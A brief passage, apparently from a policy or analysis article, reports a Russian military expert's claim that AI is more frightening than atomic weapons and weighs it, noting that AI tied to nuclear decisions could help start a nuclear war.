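Some Russian commentary is much more dramatic. In a November 2026 interview with the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, the military expert Yuri Knutov described AI as more frightening than atomic weapons. The comparison is difficult to assess because AI has uses ranging from drone camera software to nuclear warning systems. Most of these uses could not kill nearly as many people as a nuclear war, but those that affect nuclear decisions could help start one.
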